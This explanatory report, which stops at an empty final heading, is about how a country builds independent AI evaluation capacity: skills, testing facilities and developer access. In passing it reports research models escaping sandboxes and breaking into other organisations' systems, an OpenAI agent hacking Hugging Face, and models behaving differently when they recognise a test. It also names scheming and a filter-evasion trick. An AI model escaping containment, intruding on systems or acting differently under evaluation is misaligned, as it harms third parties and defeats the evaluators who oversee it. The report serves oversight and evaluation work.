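# Building a country's capacity for independent AI evaluation: skills, testing facilities and information sharing

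## What independent AI evaluation is and who carries it out

Independent AI evaluation is the testing and checking of artificial intelligence by people outside the company that built it. Most current interest is in frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best available capability. Developers, the companies that build and train these models, know more about them than anyone else does, but they also make their money by releasing them. A government, customer or insurer that wants to know whether a model is dangerous can trust the developer's account or rely on an outside evaluator. Investors mostly rely on auditors to examine company accounts, and appliance buyers mostly rely on independent laboratories to test products. A similar arrangement is beginning to develop for AI.

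The terms used in AI evaluation have no settled meanings. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with practitioners, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that "AI assurance" and "AI audit" are "so semantically charged" that it is hard to know what anyone means by them. To see how the terms differ, suppose a developer announces a new model and says it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon.

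### Evaluation, audit and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organisation that operates it. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents the large developers, describes a design that fits the bioweapon claim. Evaluators ask novices to complete a simulation of the core steps of an attack, give the model to only some of them, and compare the two groups' success rates. As a hypothetical example, if 10 in 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 in 100 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. This result doesn't show whether a 15-point increase is tolerable or whether the simulation resembles a real attack.

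The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, runs experiments of this type, which it calls human uplift studies. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* compares models with existing tools such as internet search, a sensible baseline because a novice without the model still has a search engine. Because these studies take a long time, the institute also uses automated question sets, which another language model grades, and red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand. It warns against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone.

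An audit checks whether the facts match a claim or a rule. The auditor of our bioweapon claim would begin with the developer's safety framework, a document many developers publish to say which capabilities they consider too dangerous to release without safeguards. The auditor would then check the records to see whether the participants were really novices, whether the model in the experiment was the same one that went on sale, and whether the testers tried hard to get the best performance out of it (called elicitation) or gave up after a few refusals. The auditor may also run a fresh evaluation, but the audit's product is a conclusion, with a stated degree of confidence, that people who never saw the evidence can rely on.

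A clean test result does not show that a system is safe. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification that a system is safe.

Assurance is the broadest of the three terms. Fathom defines it as measuring and judging, independently of the vendor, how far an AI system and its effects can be trusted, and telling others the result. For the new model, assurance would include the novice experiment, the audit, repeat tests after each update, and a report that an insurer or a health ministry could use.

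Some publications don't observe these distinctions. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts exploratory evaluations and monitoring as audits. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" for all these activities. Anyone reading a law or contract that requires an "audit" therefore has to check what the auditor must do.

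### First, second and third parties

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies to AI the terms auditors use to describe who checks whom. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product, so the developer's own biosecurity staff would run the novice experiment. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract does the checking, as when a ministry buying the model tests it against the terms of sale. In a third-party audit, the evaluator is neither the developer nor its customer.

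This definition is hard to apply to existing arrangements. A testing firm that the developer chooses and pays is neither developer nor customer, so the definition makes it a third party. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would agree but deny that the firm provides "external" oversight, because the developer pays it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, calls a hired auditor external and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. Sullivan, speaking to Fathom, classes audit firms in general as second parties. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) uses "second-party" for customers, related organisations and even another team inside the same organisation.

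These usages cannot be reconciled, but the label matters less than who picked the firm, who pays it, and who decides what it may publish. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools, as a case in which HireVue's control over publication distorted what the public learned. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) treats independence as a scale from low to high, which fits the hired firm better than a yes or no.

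A government institute that tests under a voluntary agreement is a third party on most of these definitions, because it has no product to sell and the developer does not pay its staff. But it has access to the model only because the developer allows it. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators who depend on good relations with a developer for access to its next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would damage those relations. Governments can also have political reasons to favour a domestic company or to embarrass a foreign one.

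Rival developers can also evaluate each other's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had carried out safety assessments of each other's systems by the end of 2025, and in September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some people think this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. A rival is a third party, and probably a very capable one, but it gains if its competitor looks bad or, when the testing is mutual, if both sides are lenient. Stein and colleagues define independence as the absence of conflicts of interest, and a rival clearly has one, so third-party status alone does not make an evaluator independent.

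### The bodies that do the work

Government institutes are the most visible evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models before release. Government bodies can draw on secret information about how attackers operate. This helps them test claims about a model's bioweapon risk, because a realistic test depends on knowing which steps an attacker would find hard.

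A small group of private organisations works on the same models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, concentrates on what models can do autonomously. Apollo Research looks for scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Brundage and colleagues list SecureBio and Irregular as other specialists. Irregular has evaluated the cyberattack abilities of an OpenAI model. The community is close-knit, and Curi reports attacks on individuals at METR for their ties to developers and to the effective altruism movement. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Companies reply that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing models.

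Commercial assurance firms are far more numerous. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British market, worth about £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024. Not all of them could test the bioweapon claim, because much of the trade concerns particular uses of AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, gave Fathom the examples of an agent that handles disputed insurance claims and an assistant that helps drivers navigate. Larger contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems for clients.

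Academics, journalists and campaigners usually have no privileged access to the systems they evaluate, but they have found things that better-placed bodies missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition products regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began doing so only after Gender Shades, an audit by the Algorithmic Justice League. It later found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

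### What third-party assessment is for

In an August 2025 technical report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives three reasons developers want outsiders to evaluate their models.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning. An assessor might rerun the tests, review their design, or check whether the results support the decision to release. In the bioweapon case, the assessor could check whether questions about laboratory protocols test ability at the step that stops most would-be attackers, or only general knowledge of microbiology.

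Robustness means that the assessor tests the same claim by different methods of its own choosing. This includes adversarial testing, in which people try to break the safeguards as an attacker would, for instance by writing a chemical in an alternative notation to get past a filter. An answer deserves more trust if two teams reach it by different methods.

Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design the novice experiment for the developer's own use. The Forum itself says that such work is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding specialist skills or staff. The work is useful but hardly counts as an independent check, though it may be what a developer means by "third-party assessments".

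The Forum's list reflects its origin, since every purpose on it serves a decision that the developer will make. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths that suit the test. The AI Security Institute adds a purpose for governments, which is to use evaluations to anticipate developments in AI and prepare for them.

### Models, systems and companies

A model is the trained network. A deployed system is that network plus whatever the developer has put around it, such as filters, web search and account monitoring. The answer to the bioweapon question depends on which of the two is tested. Testing a version with few safeguards shows what knowledge the model contains, while testing the public product shows whether a novice could get at that knowledge, so a model may fail the first test even though the product passes the second.

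Some dangers show up in neither. Brundage and colleagues mention users who break a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Finding that weakness requires examining how the developer monitors its whole platform. Other questions concern the company itself, such as whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and run it without the filters, whether staff use an unfiltered version internally, and who decides what to do when a test result falls close to the danger threshold a week before launch. Stein and colleagues divide this area into security audits, which cover protection against theft and intrusion, and governance audits, which cover how the firm manages risk.

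Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from one of its parts. At the end of 2025, outside assessors were at high risk of this error because they mostly assessed models and seldom organisations. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. METR had taken a step towards one when it reviewed the methods and evidence behind an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

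### Capacity and legal authority

What an evaluator needs in order to do any of this is capacity. Stein and colleagues, who compared auditing regimes in nine high-risk industries, break it into three parts:

- Resources are the auditor's staff, money, computing power and other means, together with the freedom to move them where the work is.
- Competence is skill and experience in the kind of audit in question.
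- Access is the extent to which the auditor can reach the necessary evidence, including data, technology, offices and staff.

(They sometimes use "capacity" more narrowly, to mean only staff and money.) In the novice experiment, resources pay for the participants and the laboratory. Competence means having biologists who know what an attacker would find difficult and engineers who can get a model to perform at its best. Access means having at least the right version of the model for long enough to test it, though people disagree about how much more an evaluator should see. Independence is separate from all three, as the example of the rival developer shows.

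Legal authority can give evaluators access, since a statute can order a developer to admit inspectors, but it does not supply experts such as virologists. Raji and colleagues found American proposals that would make regulators the main auditors of algorithms even though the regulators lacked the capacity. One bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, tried to fill the gap with 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission. The Food and Drug Administration already reviewed medical devices that use AI, but it largely deferred to the manufacturers' own benchmarks. Britain instead built capacity first. Its institute assembled one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams and tested models by agreement with the companies.

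### From 2023 to late 2026

Early in 2023 OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test GPT-4 before its release. Developers gave such access only occasionally and at their own discretion. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began work that November. In roughly its first year it published results on four large language models, tested several others before deployment and agreed to work with its new American counterpart. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the two governments found safety problems that developers then fixed.

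There was some progress after that, but not much. At the end of 2025, most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users. Those who got access before release seldom had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days. They worked under confidential contracts with the few developers willing to take part. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release.

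By September 2026, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found Anthropic and OpenAI expanding their work with outsiders amid doubts about the science and the field's independence. The White House preferred a voluntary framework and left the industry to find ways to police itself. By contrast, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme for evaluators who work inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety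 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

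## Why skills, facilities and information are each said to be necessary

The case for building up a country's evaluation capacity rests on four premises:

1. Developers don't fully know the dangers their models pose to other people, and they have a commercial reason to understate the ones they do know.
2. Publishing more cannot replace checks by outside experts, because some key details have good reason to stay secret and others are hard to interpret.
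3. A check fails if the checker lacks skill, facilities or information.
4. Markets and developers will not supply all three unaided.

If all four premises are true, a country that wants reliable checks has to help create them. The evidence is better for some of the premises than for others.

### What developers miss or play down

One weakness Brundage and colleagues find in developers' own tests is that developers can know a model well without knowing who would misuse it and how. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judges that the private sector lacks national security expertise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety rules, gives one developer only 50% for its rules on elicitation. The developer lists sensible techniques, such as fine-tuning the model and giving it tools, but offers no evidence that they match what an attacker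 would do.

The other weakness is incentive, because a safety team that calls a model too dangerous to release is holding up revenue. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Rumman Chowdhury told an October 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Princeton CITP's summary.

Developers do sometimes volunteer bad news. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. This was embarrassing, and outsiders had no way to discover it. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting it but points out that nobody outside could reproduce or verify what had happened. It is also impossible to tell from the cases developers report how often they keep quiet.

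### Why publishing more is not enough

Making developers publish more, so that anyone could check it, would be the cheapest remedy, but some details would help attackers. Developers already withhold their analyses of how a biological attack might proceed, and a full description of a safety filter would show people how to get round it. Published results are also hard to interpret without background information. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave up early, and Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether someone softened a bad finding.

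*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the best case against relying on confidential expert judgement. If evaluators examine a company and report only a verdict, nobody else can tell whether they did a good job, and a developer can get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Published evidence lets scientists elsewhere judge the evaluators. It also lets rival developers copy safety methods that work, which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons.

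But Cotra's own example shows the limits of publication. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators published an account of their methods but not their prompts or code, and Cotra accepts that developers' intellectual property will require some redactions. Someone with inside access still had to collect the evidence and decide what mattered. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Publication can't replace expert evaluators, but they should publish as much of their evidence as they safely can.

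### Removing one element at a time

Suppose a national institute is testing whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network without human help. The institute's staff understand both hacking and language models. They have plenty of computing power and a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a network for the model to attack. The developer has supplied training records and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The model is dangerous, and with these resources the institute finds out.

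Evaluators who lack skill can underestimate a model's risk. They might type in a plain request, give the model no tools and leave its extended reasoning switched off. When the model gets stuck, they would report a low risk, but after release a hobbyist could connect it to better software and succeed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that someone may discover a new technique like this after release, leaving the safeguards too weak. It also concedes that nobody knows how much elicitation is enough, since there is always some way to improve a model's performance.

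Weak testing seems to be common in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, mostly for practical uses such as medicine and law. For about two thirds of them, it could measure the gap between the model tested and the best one publicly available at the time. The median gap was about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Small shortfalls may also compound. If nine settings are slightly wrong and each lowers performance by 10%, the model shows only 39% of its ability (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The paper presents this calculation as an illustration, because in practice one setting can make up for another.

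These figures do not separate a lack of skill from other causes. Researchers may have used old models because new ones cost too much or because journals are slow, and among the 746 papers that gave a test date, the gap was only about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor also do not know whether better testing would have changed any particular result. But the study shows what outside testing often looks like when nobody has built capacity for it.

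Lack of skill can also cause false alarms. A tester who cannot tell working attack code from a convincing fake may report a danger that isn't there.

Skilled staff can still miss what a model can do if they lack the facilities to test it enough times. In a hypothetical case where a model succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000, an institute that can run only 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. One success in 1,000 may be enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors usually have a fraction of a developer's computing budget, and some struggle with very low limits on how many requests they may send.

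If a sandbox is bad, the test itself can do damage. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites the break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models as evidence that the ability to check AI is falling behind. Taylor runs an AI company and argues for public testing tools, but the incidents are not in dispute. They happened at some of the richest companies in the field, so money alone isn't enough for good containment. An institute that doubts its sandbox may also skip the most informative test.

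Finally, an institute that has the skills and facilities but lacks the information sees only the finished product's answers. If the model declines to attack the network, the staff can't tell whether it is unable or unwilling. The model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model that can recognise tests could look harmless to evaluators and act differently once released. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with users who appeared to be AI lab employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do.

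The institute may also test too late, because the danger can arise inside the company months before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident for this reason. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work it recommends, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

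Evaluators could perhaps allow for these gaps. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a safety margin above it. This is sensible when testers know roughly how much they missed. Otherwise they have to guess the margin, and may block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one.

### How far one element can stand in for another

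Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are the best option for evaluating AI without developers' cooperation. An institute can practise elicitation on them, retrain them, remove their refusals and study their internals. This is a cheap way for a country to build skill. The work can also produce real findings about those models, and NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) accepts that some evaluations need no collaboration from developers.

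But evaluators can learn little from an open model about whether a different, closed model is safe to release, and nothing about how the closed model's developer monitors accounts or protects the weights. Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing proposals to closed models partly because open models have such different safeguards and governance. Evaluators can therefore train on open models without shared information, but they need that information to judge a closed model.

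Better access can make up for some missing skill. If the developer provides a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the institute doesn't need staff who are good at tricking the model into answering. But further access soon stops making up for missing skill. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. The access Chiodo wants most is to people.

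Information sharing also depends on facilities, because developers are more willing to share when testing takes place somewhere secure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible, but finds a gap between what is feasible and what exists. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because results are hard to trust without it. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to.

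A country with skilled evaluators may still rely on others to run its tests. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and Britain, staff of Kenya's AI institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined this exercise, two others like it and 12 African evaluation projects. It found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since the paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Even so, a country in this position may be unable to repeat a test when a result looks odd or when its partners lose interest.

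### Whether markets and developers will supply them

Consumer products are an encouraging precedent for leaving this to the market, though Brundage and colleagues add that it has often taken regulation to bring in every manufacturer. Shops, insurers and buyers wanted proof that appliances were safe, and large testing firms grew up to provide it. The mark of one of them, UL, appears on 22 billion products a year. In medicine, Brundage and colleagues note, American drug makers needed approval before sale only after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people.

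Another problem in AI is that customers can't easily tell careful developers from careless ones. A careful developer pays for outside tests, but a careless rival can make similar claims without paying for any.

Britain has a large assurance market, but in 2025 the UK government still found shortages of skills and information. Assurance firms struggled to hire people with all the skills needed, and it was unclear what those skills were. Clients withheld information because they worried about confidentiality, put delivery first or didn't realise that their systems posed risks. Some feared that sharing too much would make them less secure. The government responded by setting up a consortium to define the skills and map the information that evaluators need. It launched only in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

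Facilities are expensive. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal to enlarge the American institute CAISI, puts the cost at $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, including high-security computing. A small testing firm probably couldn't pay for that out of fees.

Developers supply some access voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that nobody forced OpenAI to start its November pilot with outside assessors. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can also decide how much to grant, and CNAS expects voluntary sharing to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more costly. The premise holds if it means that markets and goodwill will leave gaps, but not if it means that they supply nothing.

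### Boeing, Enron and Wirecard

The argument so far is only that a check fails if it lacks skill, facilities or information. Some well-known failures suggest that a check can have all three and still go wrong.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Boeing employees to act as its representatives in certifying the 737 MAX airliner, and Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. These representatives had engineering skill, the company's equipment and access to its engineers, but they worked for Boeing. In internal surveys, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA's managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, according to congressional findings reported in Axios' *House report says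 errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

The Boeing case is an imperfect test because the regulator lacked some of the facts as well as some of its independence. Plane and Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the company withheld crucial safety information.

Enron is a clearer example. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had trained accountants and access to the energy company's books. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron. Andersen was also auditing work it had helped design. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Brundage and colleagues cite both scandals as examples of how dependence on a few large clients can distort an auditor's judgement.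 They add that auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, so independence would not have solved everything.

Because of these cases, advocates of outside evaluation add independence as a further condition. One clear failure is enough to show that skills, facilities and information are not sufficient, but the cases do not show how often auditors with conflicts of interest fail. Sometimes a manufacturer can check itself. The European Union lets makers of many products declare compliance themselves, provided they test against agreed standards, keep technical records and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must review the declaration. Independence seems to matter most where a mistake would do great harm, as people usually claim about frontier AI.

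Dairy farmers, processing plants and government inspectors all test milk. Their methods and incentives differ, so one may catch what another misses. In 2008 a Chinese producer sold infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes milk appear richer in protein on standard tests, and thousands of babies were hospitalized. Chinese consumers distrusted domestic milk for at least a decade, including milk from companies that had done nothing wrong. AI evaluators face a similar risk of being misled when a developer trains a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a familiar test.

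Companies can ignore even an independent and competent evaluator. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found no specific and proportionate public response from companies to 154 of 179 significant-risk findings.

### Objections

Some critics doubt that outsiders can ever know enough to evaluate frontier models, because the people who understand the models best work for the companies that build them. CNAS agrees that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would be very hard for a small institute to assemble. The usual reply is that evaluators need not match the developer's whole staff, because they can question its engineers and bring knowledge it lacks, such as how hostile states operate. This reply is persuasive for tests of misuse, but much less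 so for questions about how a model came to behave as it does, because the developer's researchers may be the only people who have seen the relevant experiments. The objection is a reason to start training evaluators early and to be modest about what they can check in the meantime.

A more serious objection is that the science of evaluation is too immature to scale up. Krywko reports that there is no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, conclude that many existing methods are ill-suited to AI agents, which act on their own over long periods. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, at least for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.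 A country could spend a great deal on tests that reveal little and then feel safer than it is. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap", because the public believes that an audit rules out fraud when the auditor promises only reasonable assurance.

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim concedes that a score often has no clear meaning and that developers aim for known tests, but does not think this makes evaluations meaningless. Cotra's reply is more useful because it changes what the capacity is for. Cotra argues that evaluators should spend less time on verdicts and more on forming hypotheses about a model and finding inventive ways to test them. That work also takes skilled people, computing power and access, so the immaturity of the science is no argument against building them up, though it is a good argument against issuing safety certificates.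 The UK government gives a related reason for holding back from certifying assurance methods, saying that certification might imply a consensus that does not exist.

Evaluation can also cause delay. Certifying cybersecurity products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost. Frontier developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a certificate that took a year could arrive after several newer models had replaced the one it covered. Third Way's *Check before launch* argues that unpredictable and arbitrary regulation will slow innovation, and proposes a mandatory review with the same rules for every developer. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to speed up the use of AI, because hospitals, banks and insurers would trust it sooner. They point out that leaders of the aviation industry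 championed the American safety law of 1926 because they believed aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without it. For AI, this is still a forecast by people who want more auditing, while a developer that has to postpone a launch is hurt straight away.

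## The skills evaluators need and how people acquire them

A frontier evaluation needs several kinds of expertise, and hardly anyone has them all. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. Most agreed that the work takes technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of risk management. They thought a team of specialists would do better than generalists who know a little of each. The right mix of specialists depends on the claim being tested. The novice experiment, in which volunteers attempt a simulated biological attack with or without a model's help, is a good example to follow from start to finish because it requires nearly every skill an evaluator could need.

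### From threat model to report

An evaluation begins with a threat model, a written account of who might misuse the AI, what they already have and where they would get stuck. For biological misuse, writing one takes a biologist with laboratory experience, and preferably someone who knows how real attackers have behaved. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that "you cannot code for a world you don't understand." Suppose the hard part for a novice is noticing that a procedure has failed and working out why. Engineers who write the test without a biologist will probably take questions from textbooks, because those are easy to mark. The model will score well, but nobody will know whether it can help a novice diagnose a failed procedure.

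Turning the threat into an experiment requires training in experimental design and statistics. Evaluators must decide how many novices to recruit, assign them to groups at random and define success in advance. Suppose again that 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100), or about 0.053, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 25 percentage points. The model almost certainly helps, but it may help a little or a lot. With only 20 novices in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −8 to 38 points. Because that interval includes zero, a careless evaluator might report "no significant effect", which a minister could mistake for evidence that the model is harmless.

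Automated question sets need the same care. Groves and colleagues point out that a generative model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and that a changed spelling or a synonym can noticeably alter the answer. A single run is therefore weak evidence. The questions are often poor too. The research group Epoch AI reviews other people's benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight it had reviewed recently, one passed, three were flawed and four did not come with enough information to judge.

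Machine-learning engineers then prepare the model. They connect it to the tools a novice might use, check that time and length limits aren't cutting its answers short, and look for prompts or extra training that bring out more of its ability. Somebody also has to teach the participants to use the model well, since a real attacker could spend months learning. Engineers spend much of their time reading transcripts, because a broken search tool and a real lack of knowledge can produce the same low score. To tell them apart, the institute needs someone who reads what the model did and understands the software around it. Otherwise it will report faults in its own equipment as limits of the AI.

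An evaluation team holds sensitive assets, including access to an unreleased model, test questions that a developer could train on, and notes on which parts of an attack the model makes easier. An information-security specialist decides who may see or use each of these and where to keep them. Leaked transcripts of successful attempts would help attackers, and any leak might end the developer's cooperation.

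Evaluation teams need lawyers before they sign an access contract, because the contract settles what they may test and publish. A team that signs without legal advice may find out after six months' work that the developer can block the report. Lawyers also help decide what to measure when a test is meant to check compliance. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the field needs people who can "turn legal requirements into technical specifications". This is hard under the EU's AI Act, which treats explainability as an essential requirement but gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving it, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?*. An engineer working without a lawyer would have to guess what the law requires.

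Evaluators need audit judgement to decide what conclusions the results support. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) write that an auditor must judge whether the evidence is good enough for the stated purpose and state the limits of that judgement. In the novice experiment, that means deciding how far success in the simulation predicts success in a real laboratory. Auditors also need to know when to refuse work. According to Groves and colleagues, a background in risk management helps people distinguish between preparing a client for an audit and carrying one out. Someone who fails to make this distinction may approve an experiment they helped the developer design.

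Finally, evaluators need to be able to write a good report, which gives the confidence interval, the model version, the settings and a plain account of what the team did not test. A biosecurity report may need two versions, one for officials with clearance and one for the public. Report writing is the skill that technical teams are most likely to treat as an afterthought. A badly written report can waste the earlier work, because the people who decide whether to release or restrict a model will seldom read the transcripts.

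### Technical testers and governance auditors

Technical testers run the novice experiment, while a governance auditor examines the company. The auditor might ask who saw the experiment's results, whether the safety team could have stopped the launch, and whether the company followed its own written rules about dangerous capabilities. The work is mostly reading records and interviewing staff. A governance auditor doesn't need to know how to fine-tune a model, but has to recognize when an engineer's answer is evasive, which is difficult without some technical knowledge.

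The UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on research into the skills of AI auditors. The researchers found that governance roles rely more on soft skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical roles rely more on deep knowledge of complex AI systems. Both kinds of auditor need to understand legal and ethical compliance, the sector where the AI is used, and risks and how to reduce them. They must also be able to judge both an AI system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society.

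Dividing the work this way creates extra work, because the two groups have to understand each other. Groves and colleagues give the example of an engineer who needs a lawyer's help to turn a legal doctrine into a measurement, and the lawyer must first learn what the engineer needs to know. They add that small firms may find it hard to afford enough staff for the team model. A firm with four staff will have to rely on generalists.

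### How people learn the work now

According to the Turing research, assurance providers rely on training auditors in-house because the relevant courses are expensive and few are of much practical use. Courses in cybersecurity, data science, internal audit and software engineering cover some of the skills, as does the AI governance certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Britain's occupational standards, which describe what people in recognised jobs should be able to do, also include the right skills, but they don't list AI audit or specify which combination of skills it requires. People who want to become AI auditors therefore have no clear and accessible route into the job.

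The UK government published these findings in a few lines of its roadmap, without saying how many people the researchers spoke to or how they chose them, so it is hard to know how far the findings apply beyond the firms involved. The government also held a roundtable with assurance providers on auditing skills. Groves and colleagues found similar confusion about skills in their interviews, but they spoke to only 15 people, several of whom had a commercial interest in selling certificates. The similar findings make the general picture believable, but they don't show how many jobs go unfilled for lack of training.

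Learning on the job may be the right method for frontier testing. The techniques change too quickly for a textbook, and people learn elicitation mostly by working alongside someone who is good at it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, which would leave a two-year course badly out of date by graduation. But in-house training requires someone who already has the skills. A country without an experienced team has to send people abroad to learn, borrow experienced evaluators or let its staff teach themselves.

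Trainees can learn some of these skills alone by practising on open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier, so trainees can work with models close to the frontier. But they can learn how to negotiate with a developer and read its internal records only through real engagements.

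### The British roadmap

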